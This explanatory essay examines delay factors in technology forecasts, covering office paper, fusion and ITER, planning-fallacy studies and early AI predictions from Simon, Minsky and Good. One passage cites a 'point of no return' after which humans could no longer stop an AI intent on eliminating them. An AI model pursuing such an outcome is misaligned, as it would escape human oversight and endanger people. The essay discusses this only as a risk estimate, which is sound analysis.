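# Delay factors in technology forecasts, and whether transformative change that comes late is still disruptive

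## What a delay factor measures and what makes a change disruptive

A technology forecast predicts that something will happen by a given year, such as a machine doing a certain task, most firms using it, or a trade shrinking. Often it hasn't happened by then, so a common rule of thumb is to multiply the predicted wait by two or three. This multiplier, the delay factor, adjusts only the timing. Someone choosing an occupation, or a government considering whether to rewrite its labour law, also needs to know whether a change does less damage if it comes late.

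Suppose a forecaster predicts that software will replace bookkeepers in ten years, but it takes twenty or thirty. A bookkeeper who is 45 at the time of the forecast would lose her job at 55 if the forecast were right. If the change takes twenty years, she will be 65 and about to retire anyway. A 25-year-old trainee will be 45 after twenty years and 55 after thirty, so the delay may only move his job loss to a worse age. How much a delay helps depends on who holds the jobs when the change arrives and how fast it happens once it begins.

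### The delay factor

The delay factor, k, is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, with both counted from the day of the forecast:

k = (actual date − forecast date) / (predicted date − forecast date)

A delay factor is the time an event actually took divided by the forecast horizon. A factor of 1 means the event came on time, 2 means it took twice as long as predicted, and anything below 1 means it came early.

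An old forecast about office paper gives a worked example. In June 1975 *Business Week* ran an article on the office of the future, which the blog Afflictor excerpts. In it Vincent Giuliano, of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, predicted that business use of paper for records and correspondence should be declining by 1980, a horizon of about five years. According to Conversable Economist (2012), consumption of common office paper instead rose by 14.7% between 1995 and 2000, and the clear fall in North America began only around 2007. Recycling Today's *office pace* reports that US purchases of printing and writing paper slipped by 1.6% between 2000 and 2006, so the turn probably came somewhere in those years. That makes the actual wait 25 to 32 years and the delay factor between 5 and 6.4. (These figures cover somewhat different kinds of paper, so the range is rough.)

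Dividing by the horizon matters because "five years late" means little on its own. If a company promises a product in two years and delivers it in seven, k is 3.5. If a researcher predicts a result in twenty years and it takes twenty-five, k is 1.25, and most people would call that a good forecast.

Each renewed forecast has its own delay factor. If someone said "ten years from now" in 2010 and again in 2020, and the event comes in 2030, the factors are 2 and 1. If the event has not happened yet, we can only put a lower limit on k. Evelyn Berezin, who ran a maker of text-editing typewriters, recalled in the same 1975 article that the data-processing industry of the 1950s had expected the whole world to switch to computers by 1960. That had still not happened by 1975, so even if the industry formed this expectation as early as 1950, the delay factor had already passed 2.5.

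Some forecasters measure speed instead of dates. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with numbers for how AI would progress month by month. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group scored its scenario with a pace multiplier, the observed speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. It put aggregate progress on its quantitative measures at roughly 0.65, or about 65% of the predicted speed. If the pace stays constant, the delay factor is 1 divided by the multiplier, here about 1.5.

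The pace seldom stays constant, though. In general, k is 1 divided by the *average* multiplier over the whole actual wait, which nobody knows until the event has happened. Suppose an event is forecast to take ten years, but progress runs at half speed for the first ten years and at full speed afterwards. Those ten years cover five years of the predicted path, and the other five take five more, so the wait is 15 years and k is 1.5. An observer who projected from the pace in year ten would have estimated a k of 2. Such an estimate can also be too low. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it places the events of its scenario later than the 0.65 alone would.

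### Capability, deployment and impact

Anyone calculating a delay factor must first settle which event the forecast was about. A capability milestone is reached when a system can do the task, a deployment milestone when it is in wide use, and an impact milestone when jobs, prices or institutions have changed because of it. Many disputes over whether a forecast came true are about which of these milestones the forecaster meant.

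The predictions in the 1975 article were roughly right about when office computers would arrive but, for years, wrong about their effect on paper use. George Pake, who headed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, predicted that by 1995 he would have a display terminal on his desk and would call up his documents and mail on it. Desktop computers and e-mail were familiar in offices by then. Giuliano expected offices to use less paper, but Conversable Economist cites evidence that organisations' paper consumption rose by 40% when they began using e-mail.

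In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) gives rough durations for each stage. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer. He counts about sixty years for neural networks. Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption takes twenty years or more even for software, which costs nothing to copy, because firms wait to see how others fare or dislike changing their practices. Hardware takes longer. Electrification and container shipping took more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale to reshape economies. Hype, his remaining time scale, can go from nothing to advertisements on the sides of buses within a year.

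Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they jump between these scales. By his figures, someone who sees a new product and promises that it will reshape the economy in ten years can expect a delay factor of five or more, even if they are right about what the product does. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he gives an example from his own work. In 1985 he and a French group independently published the idea behind a technique robots use to map their surroundings, and it took about thirty years to start becoming practical.

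An experienced engineer drew these generalisations from cases he chose himself, and he did not count the technologies that spread faster. There are reasons to expect AI to be one of those. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander dates capability and deployment separately. His "diffusion gap" runs from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them, and he gives even odds that it lasts less than ten years. He estimates that personal computers took about twenty years to go from invaluable to ubiquitous. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' did at the same stage, and a capable enough system could do much of its own installation. The revenue comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, since a firm can buy a tool long before it reorganises work around it.

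The stages also depend on one another. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a sequence of invention, product development, adoption and wider change in organisations and laws, in which the early steps can advance only through feedback from the later ones. The program AlphaZero could generate its own practice games, and it surpassed every human at chess after three hours of training. Development of Waymo's self-driving cars goes back two decades, and the company has to learn much of what it needs on real streets. In fields that depend on such real-world experience, slow deployment also holds back capability.

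One technology can therefore have three delay factors at once. A forecaster in 2007, the year of the Urban Challenge, a US government contest for driverless vehicles, might have predicted a car that could drive itself on a public highway within five years, driverless cars in wide use within ten, and a visible national fall in the number of professional drivers within fifteen. Brooks took such a highway ride in 2012, so her capability forecast would have a factor of 1. In August 2026 he put Waymo's licensed fleet in San Francisco at about 4,000 vehicles, a tiny number compared with all the cars in the city, so her deployment forecast would have a factor of at least 1.9 (19 years over 10). A fleet of that size cannot have visibly reduced the number of professional drivers nationally, so her impact forecast would have a factor of at least 1.3 (19 over 15). The impact factor is lower than the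 deployment factor only because she allowed more time, and it will keep rising until the fall in jobs happens.

### Shift and stretch

Large changes take years to unfold, so a delay can affect when they start, how fast they proceed, or both. In a shift, the change starts later but then proceeds as fast as predicted. In a stretch, the wait before the change and the change itself both take longer than predicted, by the same factor.

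In a hypothetical forecast made in 2025, AI will replace 20% of jobs between 2030 and 2035, or 4 percentage points a year. The delay factor for the start of the change is k.

| Case | Start | End | Jobs replaced per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 2030 | 2035 | 4 points |
| k = 2, stretch | 2035 | 2045 | 2 points |
| k = 2, shift | 2035 | 2040 | 4 points |
| k = 3, stretch | 2040 | 2055 | 1.3 points |
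| k = 3, shift | 2040 | 2045 | 4 points |

Telling a stretch from a shift requires the end date as well as the starting date. In a stretch, the start and end have the same delay factor, while in a shift the end has a smaller one. For example, in a shift with k = 2, the change finishes in 2040, fifteen years after the forecast instead of the predicted ten, so the end's delay factor is 1.5. With k = 3, it is 2.

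*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to far beyond human ability over the course of 2027. The AI Futures Project calculates that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, taking about a year and a half instead of about a year.

Which pattern to expect depends partly on what causes the delay. If the same obstacle slows both the arrival of a technology and its later progress, the result looks like a stretch. Ajeya Cotra leans this way in a footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, writing that anyone who expects slower progress after AI automates science should probably expect that automation to come later too. If the delay comes from a single barrier that is eventually overcome, such as a legal ban or one missing component, the result would be closer to a shift. The change could even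 happen faster than first predicted if the technology kept improving while the barrier was in place. Alexander's estimates allow for this. His median estimate is four years from human-level to better-than-genius AI and ten years for diffusion, so by the time many firms adopt the technology, it may be much stronger than the version they were slow to take up.

### When a change is disruptive

The economic historian Karl Polanyi made the classic argument for judging a change by its speed in *The Great Transformation* (1944). His example is the English enclosures, in which landlords from the late fifteenth century fenced off open fields and commons and turned much ploughland into sheep pasture. Polanyi accepts that this was economic progress, since enclosed land was worth two or three times as much and the wool supplied a growing industry. But enclosure also destroyed houses, jobs and local food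 supplies. He argues that the outcome depended on whether the dispossessed could find other work before the losses ruined them, so the "time-rate of change" has to be compared with the "time-rate of adjustment". He credits the Tudor and early Stuart monarchs with slowing enclosure enough for people to bear it.

Polanyi's historical evidence is weaker than his concept. He concedes that the laws against enclosure never seriously obstructed it, and that a landlord could sometimes escape the penalty by ploughing one furrow across his pasture. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that royal policy saved the country by slowing the change. He also gives no figures for the rate of change or the rate of adjustment. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* treats his argument as almost a mathematical model, and adds that slowing a change does harm, because people go without the output it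 would have produced.

A change can be defined as disruptive if it alters work, income, security or institutions faster than the adjustment rate. That is the rate at which workers, firms and institutions can adapt without large losses, for instance through retirement, retraining or new law. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy in the example above can absorb the loss of 2.5 points of jobs a year. On schedule, replacement runs at 4 points a year for five years and leaves a backlog of displaced workers equal to 7.5 points. A shift leaves the same backlog whatever the value of k. A stretch with k = 2 slows replacement to 2 points a year and leaves no backlog. If the economy can absorb only 1 point a year, the backlog is 15 points on schedule, 10 with a twofold stretch and 5 with a threefold one, so even a long stretch leaves considerable harm.

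The delay gives people extra years of warning, but those years help only if people use them to train for other work or change the law. A forecast that has already failed once gives them little reason to do either.

A change is disruptive if it happens too fast for people to adjust, or if it is too large for them to adjust to at any pace. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* sets its threshold for transformative AI at changes to civilisation as a whole, and one of its examples is AI that has made 50% of people permanently unemployable. Retraining moves workers into other jobs, and retirement allows their successors to take up other jobs instead. Neither would work if half the population could do no job that an employer would pay for. Spreading the loss over thirty years instead of ten would mainly give governments longer to find another way to support people.

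The size of some harms doesn't depend directly on when or how fast they happen. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a "point of no return", after which humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Reaching that point in 2060 instead of 2035, or gradually instead of quickly, would not make the loss smaller. Delay could still change the odds of such a loss. Alexander estimates that the risk of catastrophe differs by about 20 percentage points between a very good safety team with ample computing power and years to work, and a mediocre one rushed by its company.

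## How late large collections of technology forecasts have been

If inventions usually take two or three times as long as predicted, large collections of old forecasts should show it. Researchers have scored several such collections in two ways. Some counted how many of the predicted things existed by a deadline, such as the year 2000. Others compared the year each event happened with the predicted year. Only the second method measures lateness. A deadline count scores an invention that came twenty years before the deadline the same as one that came in the last month, and it scores an invention that came a year late the same as one that is impossible.

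### Counting hits at a deadline

The best-known collection comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds grade the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the grades ran from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had materialised) to 5 (a baffling one), with 3 meaning that the innovation might still happen. About 45 of the 100 averaged 2 or better, which counted as accurate. Satellite broadcasts to homes and the business use of computers did best, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

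Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign of extreme overconfidence, but says they may have meant something weaker.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright suggests that steady trends in cost and performance were already visible in computing by 1967, so forecasters could extend them. Kay, discussing the same forecasters in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), argues that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Both accounts can be right, because Albright's scoring counts a computing forecast for 2000 as accurate even if it came true in 1980 and was therefore too slow.

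Each of the 55 or so innovations that did not arrive by 2000 either has a delay factor above 1 or will never arrive. Albright's study could not have shown whether a factor of 2 or 3 is typical, because a forecast made in 1967 for 2000 has a horizon of 33 years. A factor of 2 would put the event in 2033, and a factor of 3 would put it in 2066.

Military forecasters seem to have done better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements, with four to ten of them judging each one and giving partial credit if it was half right. The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, electronic warfare and command technologies averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged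 0.65.

That is an impressive result for such long horizons, but the criteria were fairly lenient. The judges scored capability rather than deployment, so a technology counted if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in even experimental use in any technologically developed country. Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to assess and did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. However, they turned hedged statements ("possible, if the research succeeds") into flat predictions, which worked against the forecasters.

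They also report a much smaller study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011). In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence of forecasting skill. It also doesn't show how early or late the developments came.

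Late forecasts are a little easier to tell from wrong ones when the forecasts are older. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Less than half had come true or were coming true, even though the most recent were 36 years old, so many of the others must have been very late or wrong. Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Similarly, the 1975 forecasters of office computers correctly predicted the terminals but were wrong about the paper. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy.

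### Comparing the predicted year with the actual one

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) measured lateness in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, which means a delay factor between 0.7 and 1.3. By this rule, about 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those with longer horizons.

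Much of the gap between 14% and the Army judges' 0.76 may come from differences in scoring. Suppose a 1996 forecast said a certain weapon would exist in 2020, and it went on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a hit, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the weapon arrived before their window of about 2013 to 2027.

Forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait for a technology as to underestimate it. If the usual delay factor were two to three, far more technologies would have arrived late than early.

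*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up study commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached the same conclusion with longer horizons. It collected 761 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 reports, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy, energy and resources. Mullins's team could check 435 of them, and about 35% succeeded under the same 30% rule. The success rate was 37% for technology and 18% for the economy. Unlike in the earlier study, forecasts with longer horizons did no worse than those with shorter ones.

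Mullins gives the timing errors separately for each forecasting method. Combined, the results cover 236 forecasts with an actual date. These forecasts were off by an average of about six years, early or late, and the technologies arrived on average about one year earlier than forecast. On a twenty-year horizon, a six-year error is a delay factor of 0.7 if the technology arrives early and 1.3 if it arrives late.

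Some of this earliness comes from vague wording. In 1964, forecasters at the research organisation RAND predicted a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942. Mullins removed twelve extreme errors before her statistical analysis. Nine were early arrivals, and in five of those the event had happened before the forecast. The three late ones had delay factors of about 2.3, 3.2 and 3.3, so factors of that size do occur, but they are rare among forecasts that gave a date.

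There are other reasons to treat these numbers with caution. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser concludes that such studies are hard to learn from. One 1964 forecast expected "wide access" to a central data storage facility between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Mullins compares her success rates with that of random guessing, which she puts at 21%, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that baseline convincing. Without a good baseline, it is hard to tell a skilled forecaster from one who picked easy questions.

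The forecasting project TechCast reported better results for shorter horizons. Kott and Perconti cite its report that forecasts of when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, made ten years ahead, had an average spread of +3 to −1 years. If the plus sign means late, the delay factor ranged from 0.9 to 1.3. The actual dates apparently came from expert opinion, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with sales records would be.

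### Missing late forecasts and missing early ones

Calculating a timing error requires both the predicted date and the actual date, so the average leaves out any forecast whose event has not happened. Suppose a group made ten forecasts in 2000, all for 2010. Five of the events happened, in 2008, 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016, with delay factors of 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. Their average is 1.2. The other five had not happened by 2026, so each has a factor of at least 2.6. Including them at that minimum raises the average to 1.9. If they all happen in 2040, the average will be 2.6, and if one never happens, there is no meaningful average.

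This affects the real data too. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, 187 have no actual date and are left out of her timing averages, so "equally likely to be early or late" is true only of the forecasts that came true. If about half of the 236 dated events were early or on time, the share of forecasts that came late is between 50% (ignoring the undated ones) and 72% (counting all of them as late). The higher figure is probably too high, because many of the undated forecasts concerned things like growth rates, which can be wrong without being late.

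The undated share was largest among expert forecasts, of which only 19 of 58 had an actual date. By contrast, Fye and colleagues found that experts were better than quantitative methods at predicting whether something would happen, but worse at predicting when. The difference could be due to one unusual document, the 1964 RAND report, which supplied nearly all of the expert forecasts here.

Checking too soon makes the problem worse. About 60% of the forecasts in Mullins's analysis were for more than twenty years ahead. If someone in 1975 predicted an event for 2000, the largest delay factor we could find in 2018 is 1.7, because an event with a longer delay would not have happened yet.

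Collecting famous failures creates the opposite distortion. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, 30 have a delay factor of 0.5, 40 have a factor of 1, and 30 have a factor of 3. The average is 1.45 and the median is 1. Because technologies that arrive early get little attention as forecasting errors, a writer who gathers ten famous failures will take them all from the late group and conclude that technology takes three times as long as people predict.

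Some technologies do arrive earlier than forecast. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* says that forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but gives mobile telephones and computers as examples of technologies whose success surprised even some of the people who made them. Open Philanthropy notes that people who think long-range forecasting works list forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it doesn't list embarrassing ones.

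Even in a complete collection, the average delay factor can be misleading. An event that comes in half the predicted time has a factor of 0.5, and one that takes twice as long has a factor of 2. These errors are proportionally equal, but their average is 1.25. A few very late events can therefore raise the average to two or three even when the typical forecast was close, so the median is a better guide.

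### Projects with a known design

Large projects are a useful comparison because their planners usually record a start date, a predicted finish date and an actual one. They also show how accurate completion forecasts are when the technology is not in doubt.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted an average of 34 days and took an average of about 55, a delay factor of 1.6. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. When asked how long the work would take if everything went as badly as possible, the students predicted an average of 49 days, which was still less than the average time they took.

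Further experiments suggested why. When people thought aloud about their predictions, they mostly imagined how the work ahead would go and paid little attention to earlier work. They blamed past delays on one-off causes. The bias disappeared when the experimenters made them connect their past experience to the new prediction. Observers predicting someone else's finishing time tended to overestimate it, so a delay factor taken from people predicting their own work may not fit outsiders' forecasts about the same technology.

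Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has found similar overruns on a bigger scale. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (2014), which he wrote with Atif Ansar and colleagues, compares the planned and actual construction times of 245 dams. Eight in ten were late, and construction took 44% longer than planned on average, a delay factor of 1.4. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds met both their budget and their schedule. Lateness is very common in this record, but the typical delay factor for dams and theses is well below two.

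Dam builders start with a design, so they can list the tasks and look up how long similar ones took elsewhere. If one task takes longer than planned, the rest of the list stays roughly the same. An inventor can't list all the tasks in advance. After a failed experiment, the inventor may discover three unexpected problems, or learn that the approach can't work however much time is allowed. An inventor may also find a shortcut that removes half the expected work, which rarely happens in construction. We should therefore expect delay factors to vary more for inventions than for projects, in both directions, and some inventions never to arrive. Overrun statistics are a reasonable guide to the building phase of a new technology but a poor guide to the research before it.

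### Fusion power

Fusion power has both problems. Fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and engineers have long hoped to generate electricity from it. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference in Geneva that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy.

Whether that has happened depends on the milestone. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California used lasers to set off a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser light had delivered to the target. If that counts, Bhabha's forecast had a delay factor of about 3.4. But the lasers drew far more energy from the grid than the reaction released, and no fusion plant sells electricity. If he meant power for the grid, the factor had passed 3.5 by 2026 and was still rising.

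ITER, an international experimental reactor under construction in southern France, is closer to an ordinary project, because its partners had a detailed design when they agreed to build it in 2006. But nobody had built a machine like it, and the partners have postponed its start several times. The delay factors in the table are based on the start date in the July 2024 schedule and assume no further delay.

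| Schedule set in | Planned start of operation | Delay factor if ITER starts in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 2.8 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2.7 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 1.0 |

These factors somewhat overstate the slip, because the 2016 schedule began with a brief test of an incomplete machine, followed by years of further assembly, while the 2024 schedule starts with a more complete machine. The 2016 schedule put operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that matters for power, in 2035, and the 2024 schedule puts it in 2039, a delay factor of only 1.2. Measured from the 2010 schedule, which put it in 2027, the factor is 1.7.

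An open-ended slip like this is hard to correct with a fixed multiplier. In 2010, doubling the official wait would have put ITER's start in 2028, and tripling it would have given 2037, fairly close to the current plan. But applying the same rule to the 2024 schedule gives 2044 or 2054. Planners may learn from earlier mistakes when they revise a schedule, and a fixed multiplier doesn't account for how much they have already corrected. ITER is also an experiment that will not generate electricity, so a commercial plant would still have to follow, with delays of its own.

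### A starting range for each type of forecast

The record supports a different range of delay factors for each kind of forecast, rather than multiplying every forecast by two or three. The ranges below are rough judgements based on the evidence above. They apply when nothing else is known about a forecast, and only if the event eventually happens.

| Type of forecast | Starting range for the delay factor |
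|---|---|
| Familiar kind of project with a finished design | 1 to 1.7 |
| First project of its kind, with a design | 1.2 to 3 |
| Computing or communication, extending a steady trend | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Other new technology whose principle already works | 0.7 to 3 |
| Technology that still needs a scientific breakthrough | 0.5 to well above 3 |

The range for computing has the least direct support. Its lower end reflects the technologies that arrived early, and its upper end is a guess based on high hit rates, which don't measure lateness. None of these collections is mainly about AI. Researchers have assembled separate sets of AI predictions and surveys.

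For the last two rows, the chance that the event never happens matters as much as the multiplier. Roughly half of the 1967 innovations outside computing had not appeared by their deadline, and some, like long human hibernation, may never appear. Given what Wise found, forecasts about effects on jobs or habits should have a wider range than forecasts about the technology behind them.

A forecast that has missed its date needs a new range, because the time that has passed rules out the lower delay factors. The chance that the technology will never work has also gone up, unless its developers can show progress in the meantime.

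## Early predictions of computer chess and human-level machines

The best-known overoptimistic forecasts about AI come from the field's first fifteen years or so, when some of its founders expected machines to match people within a decade or two. Their forecast about chess eventually came true, so we can calculate its delay factor, but we can only put lower limits on the delay factors for their forecasts about general ability.

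### A chess champion within ten years

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, his collaborator on some of the first programs meant to solve problems the way people do, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It contains four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes in full. The most famous is that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. The others, about mathematics, music and psychology, are harder to score. For example, one was that a computer would write music that critics would credit with "considerable aesthetic value", and Simon told his audience that a competent judge already found one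 computer's compositions interesting.

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. This was 39.5 years after Simon's talk, a delay factor of 3.95 on his ten-year forecast. Deep Blue never held the official title, but Simon had allowed for rules that kept computers out. Doubling his ten years would have given 1977, and tripling them would have given 1987, still a decade too early.

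Simon and Newell based their forecast on programs that could prove theorems in logic, tell the letter A from the letter O, or play rudimentary chess. They thought people solved hard problems with rules of thumb that researchers were beginning to understand, and that any large, fast computer of the day could run such rules. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of a chess player who read about the program behind the chess forecast and laughed because they knew too much about the game to believe it.

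The chess programs that eventually succeeded relied much more on search. Michie (1973) explains in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that such a program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies as far as time allows. It scores the position at the end of each sequence, then works backwards, assuming that each side will pick its best move. Every extra move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions. Simon and Newell underestimated how much computing power this would take and how much detailed chess knowledge the scoring would need.

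Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe the chess machine their team built. An earlier machine, Deep Thought, searched about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Deep Blue used 480 specially designed chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match, about 180 times Deep Thought's rate. In three minutes it could typically examine every sequence of about twelve moves, six by each side, and it followed forcing sequences further. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human rate at two positions a second.

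Speed alone had not been enough. A version of Deep Blue that searched 50 to 100 million positions a second lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in February 1996. The team then more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of its time on how the machine scored positions because it judged the search already good enough. The new chips recognised over 8,000 features of a position, such as trapped pieces or an exposed king, some of which the team added after test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Once the method worked, hardware soon became less of an obstacle. Hsu (1999) wrote in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that a newer chip might let a desktop computer or even a laptop beat the world champion.

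### Machines that could do any work

Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this prediction to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960. At the end of 2026, the delay factor is at least 3.3 (66 years elapsed divided by the 20 predicted), or 3.05 if we count from 1965.

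Current systems don't meet Simon's wording. "Any work" includes manual work, and no robot can yet go into an unfamiliar house and repair the plumbing, or look after a frail patient through the night. If Simon had limited his claim to work done at a computer, current systems would come much closer to meeting it, and whether they did would depend on how long the tasks were and how much human checking we allowed.

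Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level machines, because in the same passage Simon explained which jobs people would keep. Simon argued from comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at. Suppose a machine is ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at digging. If there aren't enough machines for both jobs, they should do the bookkeeping and people should do the digging. Simon expected people to keep work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting customers face to face.

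This shows that his forecast about jobs was much milder than his forecast about capability. He expected a change in which jobs people did, though someone who quotes only the famous sentence would conclude that he expected mass unemployment by 1980. His meaning is still uncertain, since comparative advantage applies even when machines are better at everything.

In a November 1970 *Life* article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in "three to eight years", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The forecast became famous, but Minsky said he never made it. If the quotation were genuine, even the eight-year estimate would now have a delay factor of at least 7.

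Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print, and later told an interviewer that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, recalled that Darrach described a robot doing things he had never seen it do. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". We can't be sure what Minsky said in conversation, but the quotation is too doubtful to use in calculating a delay factor.

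Minsky's own writing is a better source. In 1967 he predicted that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. Taking a generation as 25 to 30 years, the delay factor is between 2 and 2.4, far below the figure from *Life*, if the prediction is coming true about now, which is disputed.

The mathematician I. J. Good, unusually, revised his forecasts in print. In 1962 he guessed that machines would design better machines and transform science by 1978. In 1970 he predicted a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. The delay factors for these forecasts are now at least 4 and 2.3, respectively. The second is lower mainly because he predicted a wait of 24 years instead of 16.

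### What other researchers expected

Simon, Minsky and Good were prominent, but it is unclear how many of their colleagues agreed with them. Muehlhauser read histories of AI and looked up many early forecasts in their original context. He thinks the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers have often exaggerated it. Most early papers contained no prediction of when human-level machines might arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. But Muehlhauser found only one early AI scientist who seemed sceptical, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Muehlhauser guesses that John McCarthy, another AI pioneer, was about as hopeful as Simon and Minsky.

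At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. The optimists did not persuade everyone. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, answered another of Minsky's predictions by asking, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Shannon argued that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which large groups of parts worked together and no single part had an easily described function. The neural networks behind today's AI roughly fit that description.

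Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours in the 1960s, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours. He admits he can't know this, because he already knew how the predictions turned out. Shannon's objections at least show that it was possible to foresee the delay.

The best evidence of wider opinion is a 1972 poll, which Michie reported in 1973. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated how long it would take to build a system with adult human intelligence. The table shows the share who gave each answer, as reported by Muehlhauser, and adds the delay factors as of the end of 2026.

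| Expected wait | Share of answers | Delay factor so far |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | at least 2.7 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | at least 1.1 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | not yet late |

About three-quarters therefore expected a wait of more than twenty years. If today's best systems already have adult human intelligence, the first two figures are approximate delay factors instead of lower limits, but their values hardly change. Either way, the typical respondent's forecast was far more accurate than Simon's.

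Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the poll's median answer at fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually thirty to forty. The poll offered only about five options, so some people who chose fifty may have meant thirty-five. But it drew 63 answers to this question, and Grace knew of only eleven other predictions from before 1980. She accepts that AI researchers may have been extremely optimistic very early on, but by 1972 their views were close to those in later surveys.

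### Predictions that stay about twenty years away

If AI researchers had learned from these failures, later forecasts might allow more time. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 to a single date and measured how many years ahead it was. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

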